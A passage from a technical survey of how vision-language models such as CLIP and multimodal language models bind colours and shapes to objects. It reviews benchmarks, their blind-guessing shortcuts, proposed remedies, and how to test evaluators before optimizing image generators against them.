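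Adding objects makes the task harder for the image encoder. When Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of shapes from two to ten, probe accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 on images but stayed above 0.8 on captions. They suggest this is because objects in a crowded picture overlap, while words in a caption remain separate tokens. Higher resolution helps somewhat. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), raising CLIP's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased the measured binding information on every dataset, including one of natural photographs.

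They also gave CLIP a version of the search task that Treisman and Gelade had used with people. The target was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so neither colour nor shape alone identified it. A linear classifier on the image vectors detected the target with over 80 per cent accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. CLIP performed at chance on the same scenes when it had to choose between a caption that mentioned the red sphere and one that did not.

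This is the pattern of the algebra with ρ near zero, in which each encoder has the pairing but the two use different directions for it. If so, turning one set of directions towards the other should restore the margin. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied every caption vector by a matrix A before comparing it with the image:

score = v · (A c)

They kept the encoders frozen and trained only A, starting from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and using the contrastive loss on batches that included the swapped captions. For the larger CLIP model, this meant training about 590,000 parameters instead of the full network's 428 million. Accuracy rose from near chance to between 0.94 and 0.97. On the harder task of finding the right caption among all captions in the set, it rose from 0.36 to 0.93 for the coloured shapes and from 0.06 to 0.90 for the third set. These gains contradict the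 claim that re-projection cannot help.

Training the map without deliberately swapped captions gave results that support the account of the shortcut. On the synthetic sets, the map worked almost as well without them. Those sets have only 192 possible two-object scenes of coloured shapes, so an ordinary batch will often contain a swapped caption by accident. On the photographs from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the map raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.69 when trained with swapped captions, but only to 0.64 without them.

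A map trained on photographs from the COCO dataset lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy at naming the object in an ImageNet picture from 0.56 to 0.46, while one trained on a larger web collection lowered it to 0.51. The map leaves the image vectors unchanged, so a team can keep a stored image collection and apply the map only when it needs to check pairings.

### Pairs the map has not seen

The high accuracies came from scenes that combined familiar coloured objects in new pairs. A brown cube might appear beside a red cylinder for the first time, but the map's training data had included both objects. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained the map on an older dataset that withholds some coloured objects from training entirely. On those objects, it scored 1.29 per cent and a fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.25 per cent. Both scores are far below chance, so the models must have systematically ranked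 wrong answers above right ones. When the researchers reshuffled the data so that every coloured object appeared in training, the map scored 94.3 per cent.

*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* reports a milder version of the same problem. In its synthetic tests, all nine CLIP models became steadily less accurate as fewer of the test pairs had appeared in training.

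Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) offer an explanation in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* They first estimated a vector for each coloured object by averaging the vectors of scenes that contain it, separately for each position. Sums of these object vectors accounted for 84 per cent of the variance in CLIP's image vectors and 92 per cent in its caption vectors. Sums of separate colour and object-type vectors accounted for 71 and 84 per cent. Most of a scene's vector is thus a bag of features, as Kang and colleagues assume, but not all of it. Very roughly, the remainder corresponds to k = 0.6 for images and 0.4 for captions in the orthogonal model.

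To check that the remainder holds the pairing, they subtracted the feature vectors from each scene and trained new probes on what was left. The probes now identified the features only around 5 per cent of the time, but they still identified the objects 85 per cent of the time from images and 99 per cent from captions. When the whole object vectors were subtracted instead, the probes could identify neither the features nor the objects.

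CLIP therefore does have pair components, but they seem to follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its features and tested them on objects left out of training. For the image encoders, a probe could read the separate features from the predicted vectors but almost never identified the new objects, with accuracy under 20 per cent. If the vector for "brown cube" cannot be worked out from "brown" and "cube", a linear map that matches the two encoders on red cubes and brown spheres cannot match them on brown cubes. The small synthetic sets hide this problem because the coloured-shapes set has only 24 kinds of object, few enough for a matrix with 768 rows to learn each one separately.

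A two-encoder model can avoid this defect. Uselis and colleagues trained such models from scratch on artificial scenes, with swapped objects among the wrong answers, and scored them by cosine similarity. They tested only on objects whose combination of features had never appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, a model had to be trained on about half of them before it reliably recognised the rest. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30 to 40 per cent.

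The successful models' vectors fitted a formula with products in it. In its simplest form, the pair component comes from multiplying a colour vector and a shape vector entry by entry:

red cube → u(red) + u(cube) + w(red) × w(cube)

Here w is a second set of learned vectors. The rule gives a component for every pair, including pairs absent from training, so if both encoders learn it, they will also agree on new pairs. The same formula failed to describe the pairing in CLIP's own vectors. These experiments answer the impossibility argument better than a theoretical counterexample, because the models learned to bind with one vector per scene and an ordinary cosine. But the experiments were artificial. In the main ones, both encoders took strings of symbols as input, and each "caption" named only one feature or object. Nobody has yet shown that CLIP can learn the product rule from web photographs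 and captions.

### Comparing parts before pooling

The other remedy is to compare parts of the picture with parts of the caption before each is reduced to a single summary vector. CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each small square patch of the picture, and its text encoder produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word), but ordinary scoring uses only the two summary vectors.

Kang and colleagues compute the cosine between every token and every patch, giving a 30 × 197 grid they call a dense cosine similarity map. In an ideal map for "a red cube and a blue sphere", the rows for "red" and "cube" would have high values at the same patches. If the colours in the caption were swapped, the rows for "blue" and "cube" would have high values at different patches, even though the words are next to each other. In real maps, a word often has a low cosine with the patches that show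 its object, so Kang and colleagues train a small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in a grid, to compute a score from the map alone.

They trained it on about 20,000 examples that included swapped pairs. Accuracy rose from 63.1 to 95.7 per cent on composite pictures made from a dataset of natural colours, where chance is 50. On a test with coloured shapes, where chance is 25, it rose from 20.2 to a still poor 39.9. On the photographs from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, it rose from 61.8 to 68.1, below NegCLIP's 72.4. The model remained weak on long sentences. On SugarCrepe captions with two objects exchanged, the version trained on synthetic pictures did no better than CLIP, and having a language model simplify the captions raised accuracy by only about four points.

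The network also became worse at plain recognition. Accuracy fell from 67.7 to 43.7 per cent on a set of 102 kinds of flower, and from 82.6 to 79.2 per cent on a set of common objects. Kang and colleagues call the loss minimal compared with that of several larger multimodal models, which did much worse on both sets. It would still be a large loss for someone choosing among flower pictures. Each picture also takes more storage, because it now needs 197 vectors instead of one.

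Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) use a more direct method in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*. Without changing the encoders, they cut each picture into overlapping crops of several sizes and split each caption into phrases such as "red cube" and "blue sphere", keeping the full caption as well. They find the crop with the highest cosine for each phrase, then average those cosines. A crop that contains only the cube has no second colour to confuse with the first, so the method is a mechanical version of attending to one object at a time.

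Each test item has two rendered pictures and two captions, and a model must match them correctly in both directions. Random scores would pass 16.7 per cent of items. CLIP passed 1.5 per cent of the colour swaps with ordinary scoring and 76.5 per cent with image crops. Newer models of the same type passed about 4 to 6 per cent without crops and between 91 and 97 per cent with them. Splitting captions into phrases with ordinary grammar software worked about as well as using perfect phrases. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), which describes an earlier form of the method, also reports that the gains depend on the crops.

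The method does much less for other properties. CLIP passed only 4.7 per cent of items in which the objects had exchanged sizes, probably because the procedure enlarges every crop to the encoder's input size, which makes a small cube look like a large one. A crop around one object is also not much use for counting, and CLIP's score on items about the number of objects fell slightly, from 3.3 to 2.5.

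Crops also require much more computation. The version that worked best runs the image encoder on 270 crops per picture, so picking the best of ten pictures takes 2,700 runs instead of 10. To avoid this, Miranda and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 13.3 million parameters, that takes the patch and token vectors together as input and returns a score. Averaged over all four kinds of swap, it raised CLIP from 1.4 to 15.1 per cent, which is still no better than random scores. It raised Perception Encoder, a newer model, from 8.5 to 30.0 per cent. The transformer has to run again for every combination of picture and caption, whereas comparing ordinary CLIP vectors takes only one multiplication.

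The same transformer achieved nothing on these items when it received only the two pooled vectors, and fine-tuning all of CLIP barely helped. Miranda and colleagues conclude that pooling is the bottleneck, although the linear map recovered the pairing from pooled vectors. The map's training and test scenes came from the same synthetic sets, whereas Miranda and colleagues trained on photographs and tested on rendered shapes. If pooled vectors hold the pairing in a form that has to be learned pair by pair, both results are expected, and comparing parts has an advantage on unfamiliar material because it relies much less on that form.

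Matching crops to phrases doesn't penalize extra objects. Each phrase needs only one good crop, so a picture with a red cube, a blue sphere and an unwanted blue cube can match both "red cube" and "blue sphere" perfectly. Only the full caption's score could penalize the extra cube, and that score still comes from the same pooled vectors.

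## Tests of binding and the shortcuts through them

A swap score depends on the test as well as the model. The answers to some well-known binding tests are so easy to guess that a program can do well without seeing the pictures.

Ordinary retrieval tests, in which a model must find a picture's caption among thousands, barely measure binding. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in COCO captions, BLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 69.0 per cent of pictures, compared with 81.4 per cent when the words were in order. Models can use the same shortcut on these tests as in contrastive training, so a test of binding has to include a wrong answer made of the same parts as the right one.

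### Two pictures and two captions

Guessing passes half the items in a swap test with two captions per picture, and a fifth of them when there are four wrong captions. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, introduced a stricter format. Four experts assembled 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. One item pairs "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" with "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Suppose a scorer gives it these invented scores:

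| | Caption 1: plants surround bulb | Caption 2: bulb surrounds plants |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1: plants around a bulb | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Picture 2: plants inside a bulb | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The text score is 1 if the scorer rates the right caption higher for each picture. Here the text score is 1, since 0.30 is higher than 0.29 and 0.34 is higher than 0.33. The image score is 1 if the scorer rates the right picture higher for each caption. Here it isn't 1, because the scorer gives caption 1 a score of 0.33 with picture 2 but 0.30 with picture 1. The group score is 1 only if both of these scores are 1, so the item fails.

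A little algebra shows how much stricter this is. Let p be half the difference between the two pictures' average scores, and q half the difference between the two captions' average scores. The effect of the pairing itself is

d = [S(I₁, c₁) + S(I₂, c₂) − S(I₁, c₂) − S(I₂, c₁)] / 4

An item passes the text test if d is larger than the size of q, the image test if d is larger than the size of p, and the group test if d is larger than both. In the table, q is 0, p has a size of 0.02 and d is 0.005. The pairing does affect the scores, but the scorer's general bias toward picture 2 is four times as strong.

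If all four scores are random, the text and image scores each have a chance level of 25 per cent. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) derives the chance level for the group score. An item passes when the two correct pairings have the two highest scores. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders of the four scores, so the chance level is 1 in 6, or 16.67 per cent. If a judge model instead made each of the four choices by a separate coin toss, its chance of passing would be 1 in 16.

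On Winoground, people recruited online scored 89.5 per cent on text, 88.5 on images and 85.5 on groups. CLIP scored 30.75, 10.5 and 8.0, and none of the other models that Thrush and colleagues tested reached chance on groups. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports group scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 of 69.75 on Winoground and 91.08 on ColorSwap. The lower Winoground score is not surprising, because that benchmark tests much more than binding. One item depends on whether "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" describes a child holding the glass or looking through it, and all ten human raters accepted that caption for both pictures.

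Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what models can do. Their alternative counts an item as correct if the two right pairings have a higher total score than the two wrong ones. In the algebra above, this requires only that d be positive, so random scoring would pass 50 per cent of the time. The invented lightbulb scores pass, with totals of 0.64 for the right pairings and 0.62 for the wrong ones. Under this measure, the result for SigLIP, a newer model of CLIP's type, rises from 10.25 to 67 per cent on Winoground and from 30.33 to 88 per cent on ColorSwap.

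This is good evidence that SigLIP's vectors contain some information about pairing, but it is less reassuring about using the score as a reward. The matching rule requires both pictures, both captions and the knowledge that they pair off one to one. An optimizer has one prompt and looks for the picture with the highest score. The caption preference q then no longer affects the comparison, but the picture preference p still does, so the wrong picture scores higher whenever p favours it by more than d.

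### ARO and the blind reader

Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted a larger test with separate scores for separate skills. They built ARO, short for Attribution, Relation and Order, from existing collections of photographs. Its attribute test has 28,748 cases, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". The relation test has 23,937, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse". In the order tests, the model has to pick the original caption over four shuffled versions of it. These were the scores in 2022, in per cent:

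| | Attributes | Relations | Order, COCO | Order, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| CLIP | 62 | 59 | 46 | 59 |
| BLIP | 88 | 59 | 32 | 37 |
| X-VLM | 87 | 73 | 36 | 47 |
| Flava | 73 | 24 | 4 | 13 |
| NegCLIP | 71 | 81 | 86 | 91 |

X-VLM and Flava are other models that relate images to text. NegCLIP is CLIP after further training on COCO, with word-swapped captions and similar-looking pictures added as wrong answers. On these figures, that training greatly improved performance, especially on word order.

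But a reader can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could choose the right caption without the image. It used Vera, a language model that rates how plausible a statement is, and a second model that rates grammar. Each chose the caption it rated higher. On 9 of 10 tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks, the better of these blind models beat all 17 CLIP models tested. Vera scored 82.6 per cent on ARO's attribute test, where the best CLIP model scored 63.4. On the COCO order test, the grammar model scored 74.3 and the best CLIP model 44.9.

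BLIP's 88 per cent on attributes is much less impressive compared with 83 than with 50. But CLIP, which scored 62, evidently made little use of the clues in the text, so its low score is still a fair sign of weak binding.

This trick does not work on Winoground, because each caption is right for one of an item's two pictures and wrong for the other. A model that ignores the pictures prefers the same caption both times and fails the item.

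NegCLIP's results by relation suggest that it had learned to detect implausible captions. Its training raised accuracy on "wearing" from 47 to 99 per cent, and swapping the order there gives an implausible caption, such as a shirt wearing a man. On "to the left of", where both orders are equally plausible, accuracy rose only from 49 to 50 per cent. This contrast is not conclusive, because all the models in the table failed on left and right, but Hsieh and colleagues then tested the explanation directly.

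### A repair that leaks

For SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write new wrong captions for COCO pictures, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical. People then removed any that were true. To balance the rest, the researchers calculated how much higher Vera rated the correct caption than the wrong one, and did the same with the grammar model. These two gaps place each item in a cell of a grid, and every cell has a mirror image in which both gaps have the opposite sign. If one cell holds 40 items and its mirror image holds 10, the procedure keeps 10 from each. After this balancing, Vera and the grammar model each pick the correct caption half the time.

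SugarCrepe also remade the old style of wrong caption for COCO pictures, to measure how much of NegCLIP's gains remained on the new test. On old-style swaps, a CLIP model fine-tuned on COCO without wrong captions scored 68.8 per cent, and one fine-tuned with swapped captions scored 94.5. On SugarCrepe's swaps, they scored 70.8 and 76.2, while people score 99.5. The gain fell from about 26 points to about 5, so most of the apparent progress had come from learning to recognise badly made captions.

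The repair soon failed. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model, fine-tuned it on COCO and then gave it SugarCrepe's captions without the pictures. It averaged 82.4 per cent to CLIP's 72.9, and scored 78.4 to CLIP's 64.0 on swapped attributes. The balancing had worked only against the two models that Hsieh and colleagues used for it. On captions with an added object, their grammar model scored 46.2 per cent, but a closely related model trained for a different task scored 96.6.

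Of the three types of evaluator that Su and colleagues tested on SugarCrepe, CLIP and the reward model HPSv3 both scored about 72 per cent, which a program that never sees the picture could match. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 95.7, well above any published blind score on this benchmark. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) reports between 91.3 and 94.7 per cent on the whole benchmark for four newer multimodal language models, and 81.0 for CLIP. However, a stronger language model may also be better at guessing blind, so each model's score should be compared with the same model's score without the picture.

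### Scoring by caption likelihood

That comparison is most important for multimodal language models, which know a great deal about what sentences normally look like. One way to get a score from such a model is to take the probability it gives to the caption, word by word, when it has the picture as input. By Bayes' rule, if the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, the difference between a caption c and its swapped version c′ splits into two parts:

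log P(c | I) − log P(c′ | I) = [log P(c) − log P(c′)] + [log P(I | c) − log P(I | c′)]

The first bracket doesn't involve the picture. If c′ is an odd sentence, this bracket alone can settle the choice.

In *An Examination of the Compositionality of Large Generative Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Li and Liang (2023) replaced the pictures in several benchmarks, including ARO and Winoground, with random noise. CLIP's accuracy fell almost to chance. LLaVA, an early multimodal language model, lost very little accuracy when they scored it by likelihood, so its original results were almost no evidence of how well it used the pictures.

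In a second experiment, with 507 photographs, LLaVA scored the true caption above shuffled versions of it 98.6 per cent of the time. When the alternatives were fluent captions of unrelated pictures, accuracy fell to about 67 per cent. For a photograph of an elderly woman near a bicycle, a caption about giraffes eating grass scored higher (0.432) than the true caption (0.405). CLIP showed the opposite pattern, making few errors on unrelated captions and many more on word order.

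Gandhi and colleagues use the probability of "yes" as the score instead of caption likelihood, much as Su and colleagues did. This score doesn't directly reward common sentences, but the model may still assign a high probability to "yes" for whatever is usually true.

The text bias matters more when the policy writes captions, because it can raise log P(c) by writing common sentences. When the policy generates images, the prompt is fixed, so log P(c) cancels when the evaluator compares two images.

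### Separating recognition from pairing

Gandhi and colleagues try to separate poor recognition of single features from trouble with whole captions. They take a caption with several parts, such as objects, attributes and relations, and replace one part at a time, for example "sofa" with "chair". They test whether the model rejects the altered caption and whether it rejects the same change in a minimal sentence, "There is a sofa in the image." Recognition is the model's accuracy on the minimal sentences. The integration gap is the fraction of that accuracy it loses on full captions, so a model that scores 80 per cent on minimal sentences and 76 per cent on full captions has a gap of 5 per cent.

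CLIP's recognition score was 69.5 per cent and its gap was 2.3. Two variants of CLIP, NegCLIP and MACCO, have nearly the same SugarCrepe score (85.0 and 84.7), but NegCLIP had a higher recognition score than MACCO (72.8 per cent against 70.8) and a wider gap (3.0 against 0.4). Among the multimodal language models, Qwen3-VL-8B had a recognition score of 89.8 per cent and a gap of 0.2.

A small gap does not establish good binding. Gandhi and colleagues only replace parts, never exchange them, and they discard replacements that already occur in the scene's annotations, so an evaluator with an accurate bag of features could pass nearly every item. Their results are more useful on crowding. Accuracy on attributes fell as captions included more attributes, even for the multimodal language models, while extra objects or relations made little difference.

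Delisle and Perona come closer to isolating the pairing of colour with object. They used an image generator to make 1,776 small edits to 80 cluttered scenes, and changed each caption to match. Some edits give one object a new colour, and others, made to the same set of scenes, exchange the colours of two objects. An edit changes 8 per cent of the pixels on average, whereas about 97 per cent differ between the two pictures of a Winoground or ColorSwap item. Across 22 models that compare an image vector with a text vector, group scores ran from 17.2 to 52.4 per cent for new colours. For exchanged colours, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8 per cent or less, so these models evidently recognise a colour much more easily than they match it to the right object.

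The second figure is far below the chance level of 16.67, but a model with a small positive d and a larger p or q also fails nearly every item, as SigLIP's results on Winoground illustrate. The figure therefore doesn't support Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment. Training on swapped captions may have helped a little with these edits, since NegCLIP scored 7.0 overall and the CLIP model of the same size scored 4.4. Delisle and Perona's claim that the training does not carry over is doubtful because they compare NegCLIP with a CLIP model that scored 7.8 but has a finer-grained image encoder and different training data.

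The edits were difficult even for stronger models. On a subset of 200 items, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer the company's best model, had a group score of 42.5 per cent when choosing between options.

### Testing an evaluator before optimizing against it

None of these benchmarks was designed to show whether an evaluator is safe to optimize against. A team that plans to use an evaluator to select or train an image generator needs to test it by swapping attributes in the picture as well as in the caption, because the optimizer will compare pictures. Closely matched pairs like those of Delisle and Perona show whether the evaluator registers the swap. But they also understate the risk from the preference p, which is small between nearly identical pictures and can be much larger between candidates from a real generator.

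The evaluator also needs two blind runs, one with the picture replaced by noise and one with the prompt removed. The second run matters because Udandarao and colleagues found that some benchmarks pair real photographs with generated wrong ones, which a model can tell apart without reading the prompt. A judge that chooses between two pictures also needs to be tested for sensitivity to their order. In Delisle and Perona's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time when the correct picture came first and 30.0 per cent when it came second.

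The test also needs hard positives, which are rewordings that keep the meaning, because swaps alone would not expose an evaluator that penalises any change of wording. "A blue sphere and a red cube" should score about as well as "a red cube and a blue sphere" for the same picture.

Some of the correct answers in a test should be unusual. An evaluator can favour a yellow banana and a brown bear from general knowledge, whatever the prompt asks for. When the prompt asks for a brown banana and a green bear, a request that one image generator has already failed, that knowledge favours the wrong answer.

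Finally, the test pictures should come from the policy itself. A team could sample several pictures per prompt and have people mark the misbindings. Among the pictures that contain every requested object and colour, the team would then count how often the evaluator ranks a correct one above a misbound one. It would have to repeat this with new samples during training, because as the policy learns to raise its score, it will soon produce pictures unlike those in the first sample.

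## Multimodal language models as judges

CLIP reduces the picture and the caption to one vector each before it compares them. A multimodal language model instead turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, each covering a small region, and processes them together with the words of a question. Its attention layers let each word take in a weighted mixture of information from the image regions and the preceding words. While processing "cube", the model can therefore use information from the region that shows the cube, including its colour. It may still use the wrong region, especially when several objects look alike.

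### From a picture to a score

The simplest way to use a multimodal language model as a judge is to ask it for a score. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) showed models two pictures for the same prompt and asked for a verdict on a five-point scale. For single pictures, they asked for a yes or no, or a rating from 1 to 10.

Whole-number ratings produce many ties. If a judge gives six of ten candidate pictures a 9, the choice among those six is arbitrary. One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns 60 per cent to "9" and 40 per cent to "8", the expected rating is 8.6, which another picture is unlikely to match exactly.

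VQAScore, a widely used metric, needs no rating scale. It puts the prompt c into a yes-or-no question about the image I and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score:

VQAScore(I, c) = P("Yes" | I, "Does this image show c?")

Su and colleagues' judge, which far outperformed CLIP on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, used the same method with slightly different wording.

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) note in *FineGRAIN* that VQAScores tend to be high, and probabilities close to 1 can hide real differences. If the log-odds of "Yes" are 5 for the correct picture and 4 for one with its colours swapped, the scores are 0.993 and 0.982. Best-of-n selection still picks the correct picture, because it uses only the order. But an added score for attractiveness can easily outweigh a difference of 0.011, and a pass mark of 0.9 accepts both pictures.

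Including the prompt in the question also has a drawback. Hayes and colleagues found that, for some kinds of error, models were more likely to call a picture correct when they had seen the prompt. If this tendency were equally strong for every candidate, it would not change the ranking. It would do more harm if it were strongest for pictures that nearly match the prompt, such as one that contains everything in the prompt but with the colours swapped.

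### Crowded scenes

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, four leading models of the time, the kind of search task that Treisman and Gelade had used with people. All four are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the pattern of errors prompted much of the later work on how these models bind attributes to objects.

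Each picture had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half the pictures also contained the target. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models were always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as objects were added. The models were instructed to describe every shape before answering, which was evidently not enough to prevent the errors.

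Counting was also accurate up to about five objects and much worse from six onwards. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. When the objects were identical, the models must have had trouble keeping them apart rather than matching colours to shapes, because swapping the colours of identical objects changes nothing.

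The scene-description task comes closer to measuring misbinding. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features could report a yellow X. Errors were most common in the scenes with the most triplets. However, the researchers measured errors by the number of edits needed to correct the model's list, which counts misread colours as well as swapped ones. Unlike the human experiments, the study did not correct for guessing, so we can't tell how many of the errors were illusory conjunctions.

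In a task with three pairs of objects, GPT-4V named all the features correctly 85 per cent of the time when the pairs shared one image and 100 per cent of the time when each pair had its own image.

### Tracking objects by position

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, matches features to objects. They gave the model a picture and a caption that left out one object, and it had to complete the caption. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the caption might be "This is an image with a red cube and a", and the next word should be "blue".

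The model identified the missing object in two steps. In its middle layers, the vector at the last word of the caption mainly reflected the object's location. A few layers later, it reflected the object's colour and shape. The model seems to find the location first and then use it to look up the features there. Assouel and colleagues call the model's internal code for the location a position ID.

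To test whether the model uses these codes, they copied activity from one run of the model into another. They took two pictures of the same two objects with their positions swapped and looked for attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that carried the location. When they copied the output of these heads from the first picture's run into the second's, the model tended to name the colour of the object that the caption had already described, because the copied location was wrong for the second picture. These heads were mostly in layers 18 to 21. In a similar test, they replaced one object, kept the locations the same, and found the heads that retrieve the features, mostly in layers 21 to 27.

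They could also cause misbindings directly. They asked the model for the colour of a given shape in pictures with four objects, and altered the part of the image vectors that attention uses to find a region. They added the average difference between two locations to one object's vectors and subtracted it from the other's. When they did this in the feature-fetching layers, the model reported the other object's colour 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of locations.

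If binding depends on position IDs, poor position IDs should cause binding errors. Assouel and colleagues compared grids in which objects shared many colours and shapes with grids in which they shared few or none. The position IDs were weaker when objects shared more features, and the model was less accurate. They then replaced the vector at the last word, in layer 18, with an average from the easier grids for the same target location:

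| Grid | Few or no shared features | Many shared features | Many shared, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that bad position IDs cause some of the errors. But the replacement also supplied the correct location, so the other half must have come from later steps or from losses in the averaging. Even the easier 4 × 4 grids repeated some features, because they had 16 objects but only nine colours and nine shapes. This may partly explain why accuracy on them was only 0.79.

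Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the position IDs. The weakening may begin in an earlier step they also found, where the model locates the objects already described in the caption by matching their features to the picture. A "green triangle" in the caption also partly matches a green X and a yellow triangle, so the model could locate it less precisely.

Qwen2-VL-7B processes all image regions in parallel but then selects a location internally, and some of its errors come from selecting badly. This complicates a common explanation of the errors. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that models misbind because they process regions in parallel without an explicit step that selects a location. Other models may not work the way Qwen2-VL-7B does. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) uses a classification in which positional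 binding is only one of three mechanisms.

### Naming coordinates before answering

People avoid most illusory conjunctions by attending to one object at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can do something similar by writing each object's coordinates before it answers.

They first examined how models represent a single object. Each picture showed one letter, in one of four shapes and one of four colours, and each combination appeared at 81 locations. For each combination, they averaged the vectors of the region containing the letter. In a compositional code, which reuses the same components for each colour and shape, a red L should be moderately similar to a red T and to a green L. In a conjunctive code, which has a separate vector for each combination, a red L should be no more similar to a red T than to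 a green T.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The similarities also correlated more strongly with the compositional pattern in two other open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46).

If objects that share one feature have a similarity of 0.5, and the comparison includes each combination's similarity to itself, the two ideal patterns have a correlation of 0.63 with each other. A purely compositional code would therefore also produce the 0.63, so the figure is not evidence that the code is partly conjunctive. But the test could miss a modest component for the pair, like the one in CLIP's vectors. In the orthogonal model, a code whose pair component has a weight of k = 0.5 would still have a correlation of more than 0.99 with the compositional pattern.

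Shared components should make an object hard to find among others that resemble it. Haputhanthri and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention in scenes with one target and 49 distractors. A third of the distractors had the target's colour, a third had its shape and a third had neither. Distractors that shared a feature with the target drew more attention than those that shared none.

To see what pointing changes, they studied Molmo-7B, an open model trained to give coordinates for objects. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the object at that location, although its training had not directly rewarded this. Attention matched the object's location most closely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. It also kept track of its progress.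 When they moved its attention to an object later in its usual order, it continued from there and skipped the objects in between, but moving its attention back to an earlier object did not make it start again from that point.

They then trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to list every object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. For the search task, they trained both on 2,000 scenes of 50 letters with at most one target, and tested them with colour-shape combinations that had never been targets in training. Both were almost perfect with one target. With more targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that listed the objects first stayed accurate. The direct version had evidently learned something specific to its training scenes, perhaps to detect a single odd item, rather than how to find the target.

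The difference was just as clear in counting. Both versions were trained on scenes of up to 10 objects. On larger numbers, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero, while the pointing version generalised well to scenes of 11 to 15. The pointing version also did better on photographs with more objects than in training, though both versions performed poorly on photographs even at numbers seen in training.

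Haputhanthri and colleagues got the best results from writing each object's coordinates immediately before its description. Replacing the coordinates with dots, putting them after the description, or giving the direct version a longer prompt worked less well. This may explain why the models that Campbell and colleagues tested still failed when they described every shape. Telling a model to point was not enough without training, since the untrained Qwen model counted very badly when given that instruction.

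Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors. Their search results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because every test condition they list contains at least one target. A model that always answered "True" would get all of those scenes right. These conditions therefore cannot reveal the error that corresponds to an illusory conjunction, which is reporting a target that is absent. The counting result and the drop in attention to distractors after training support their explanation, but neither measures how often the model pairs a colour with the wrong shape.

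Campbell and colleagues predicted that extra training on crowded scenes could reduce misbinding only by making the code more conjunctive, which would hurt performance on new combinations. In the experiment, the direct version generalised badly to new numbers of objects but handled new combinations well when there was one target. The artificial two-encoder models of Uselis and colleagues also learned a product rule that binds features and extends to unseen pairs, so better binding need not hurt performance on new combinations.

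If a judge pointed to each object it listed by giving coordinates, a person could check the list against the picture. But the training needs examples with known coordinates, which are easy to produce for generated scenes of letters and much harder to produce for the range of pictures that a judge has to score. Haputhanthri and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a way around this problem. They did not test the trained models as judges of generated images.

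These findings about internal mechanisms all come from open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, and they may not carry over to the largest closed models. Outsiders cannot inspect those models' attention, so the available evidence is how well their verdicts match human judgments.

### Agreement with people

Parthasarathy and colleagues tested whether judges could tell if a caption correctly gave the relative direction of two household objects in a picture. A person was right 99 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 75 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A small LLaVA model improved from 52 to 91 per cent after training on the task, so the weakness was at least partly due to a lack of training. These models are old too, and judging direction is not the same as binding colours to objects, but both require the judge to register how the parts of a scene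 relate to each other.

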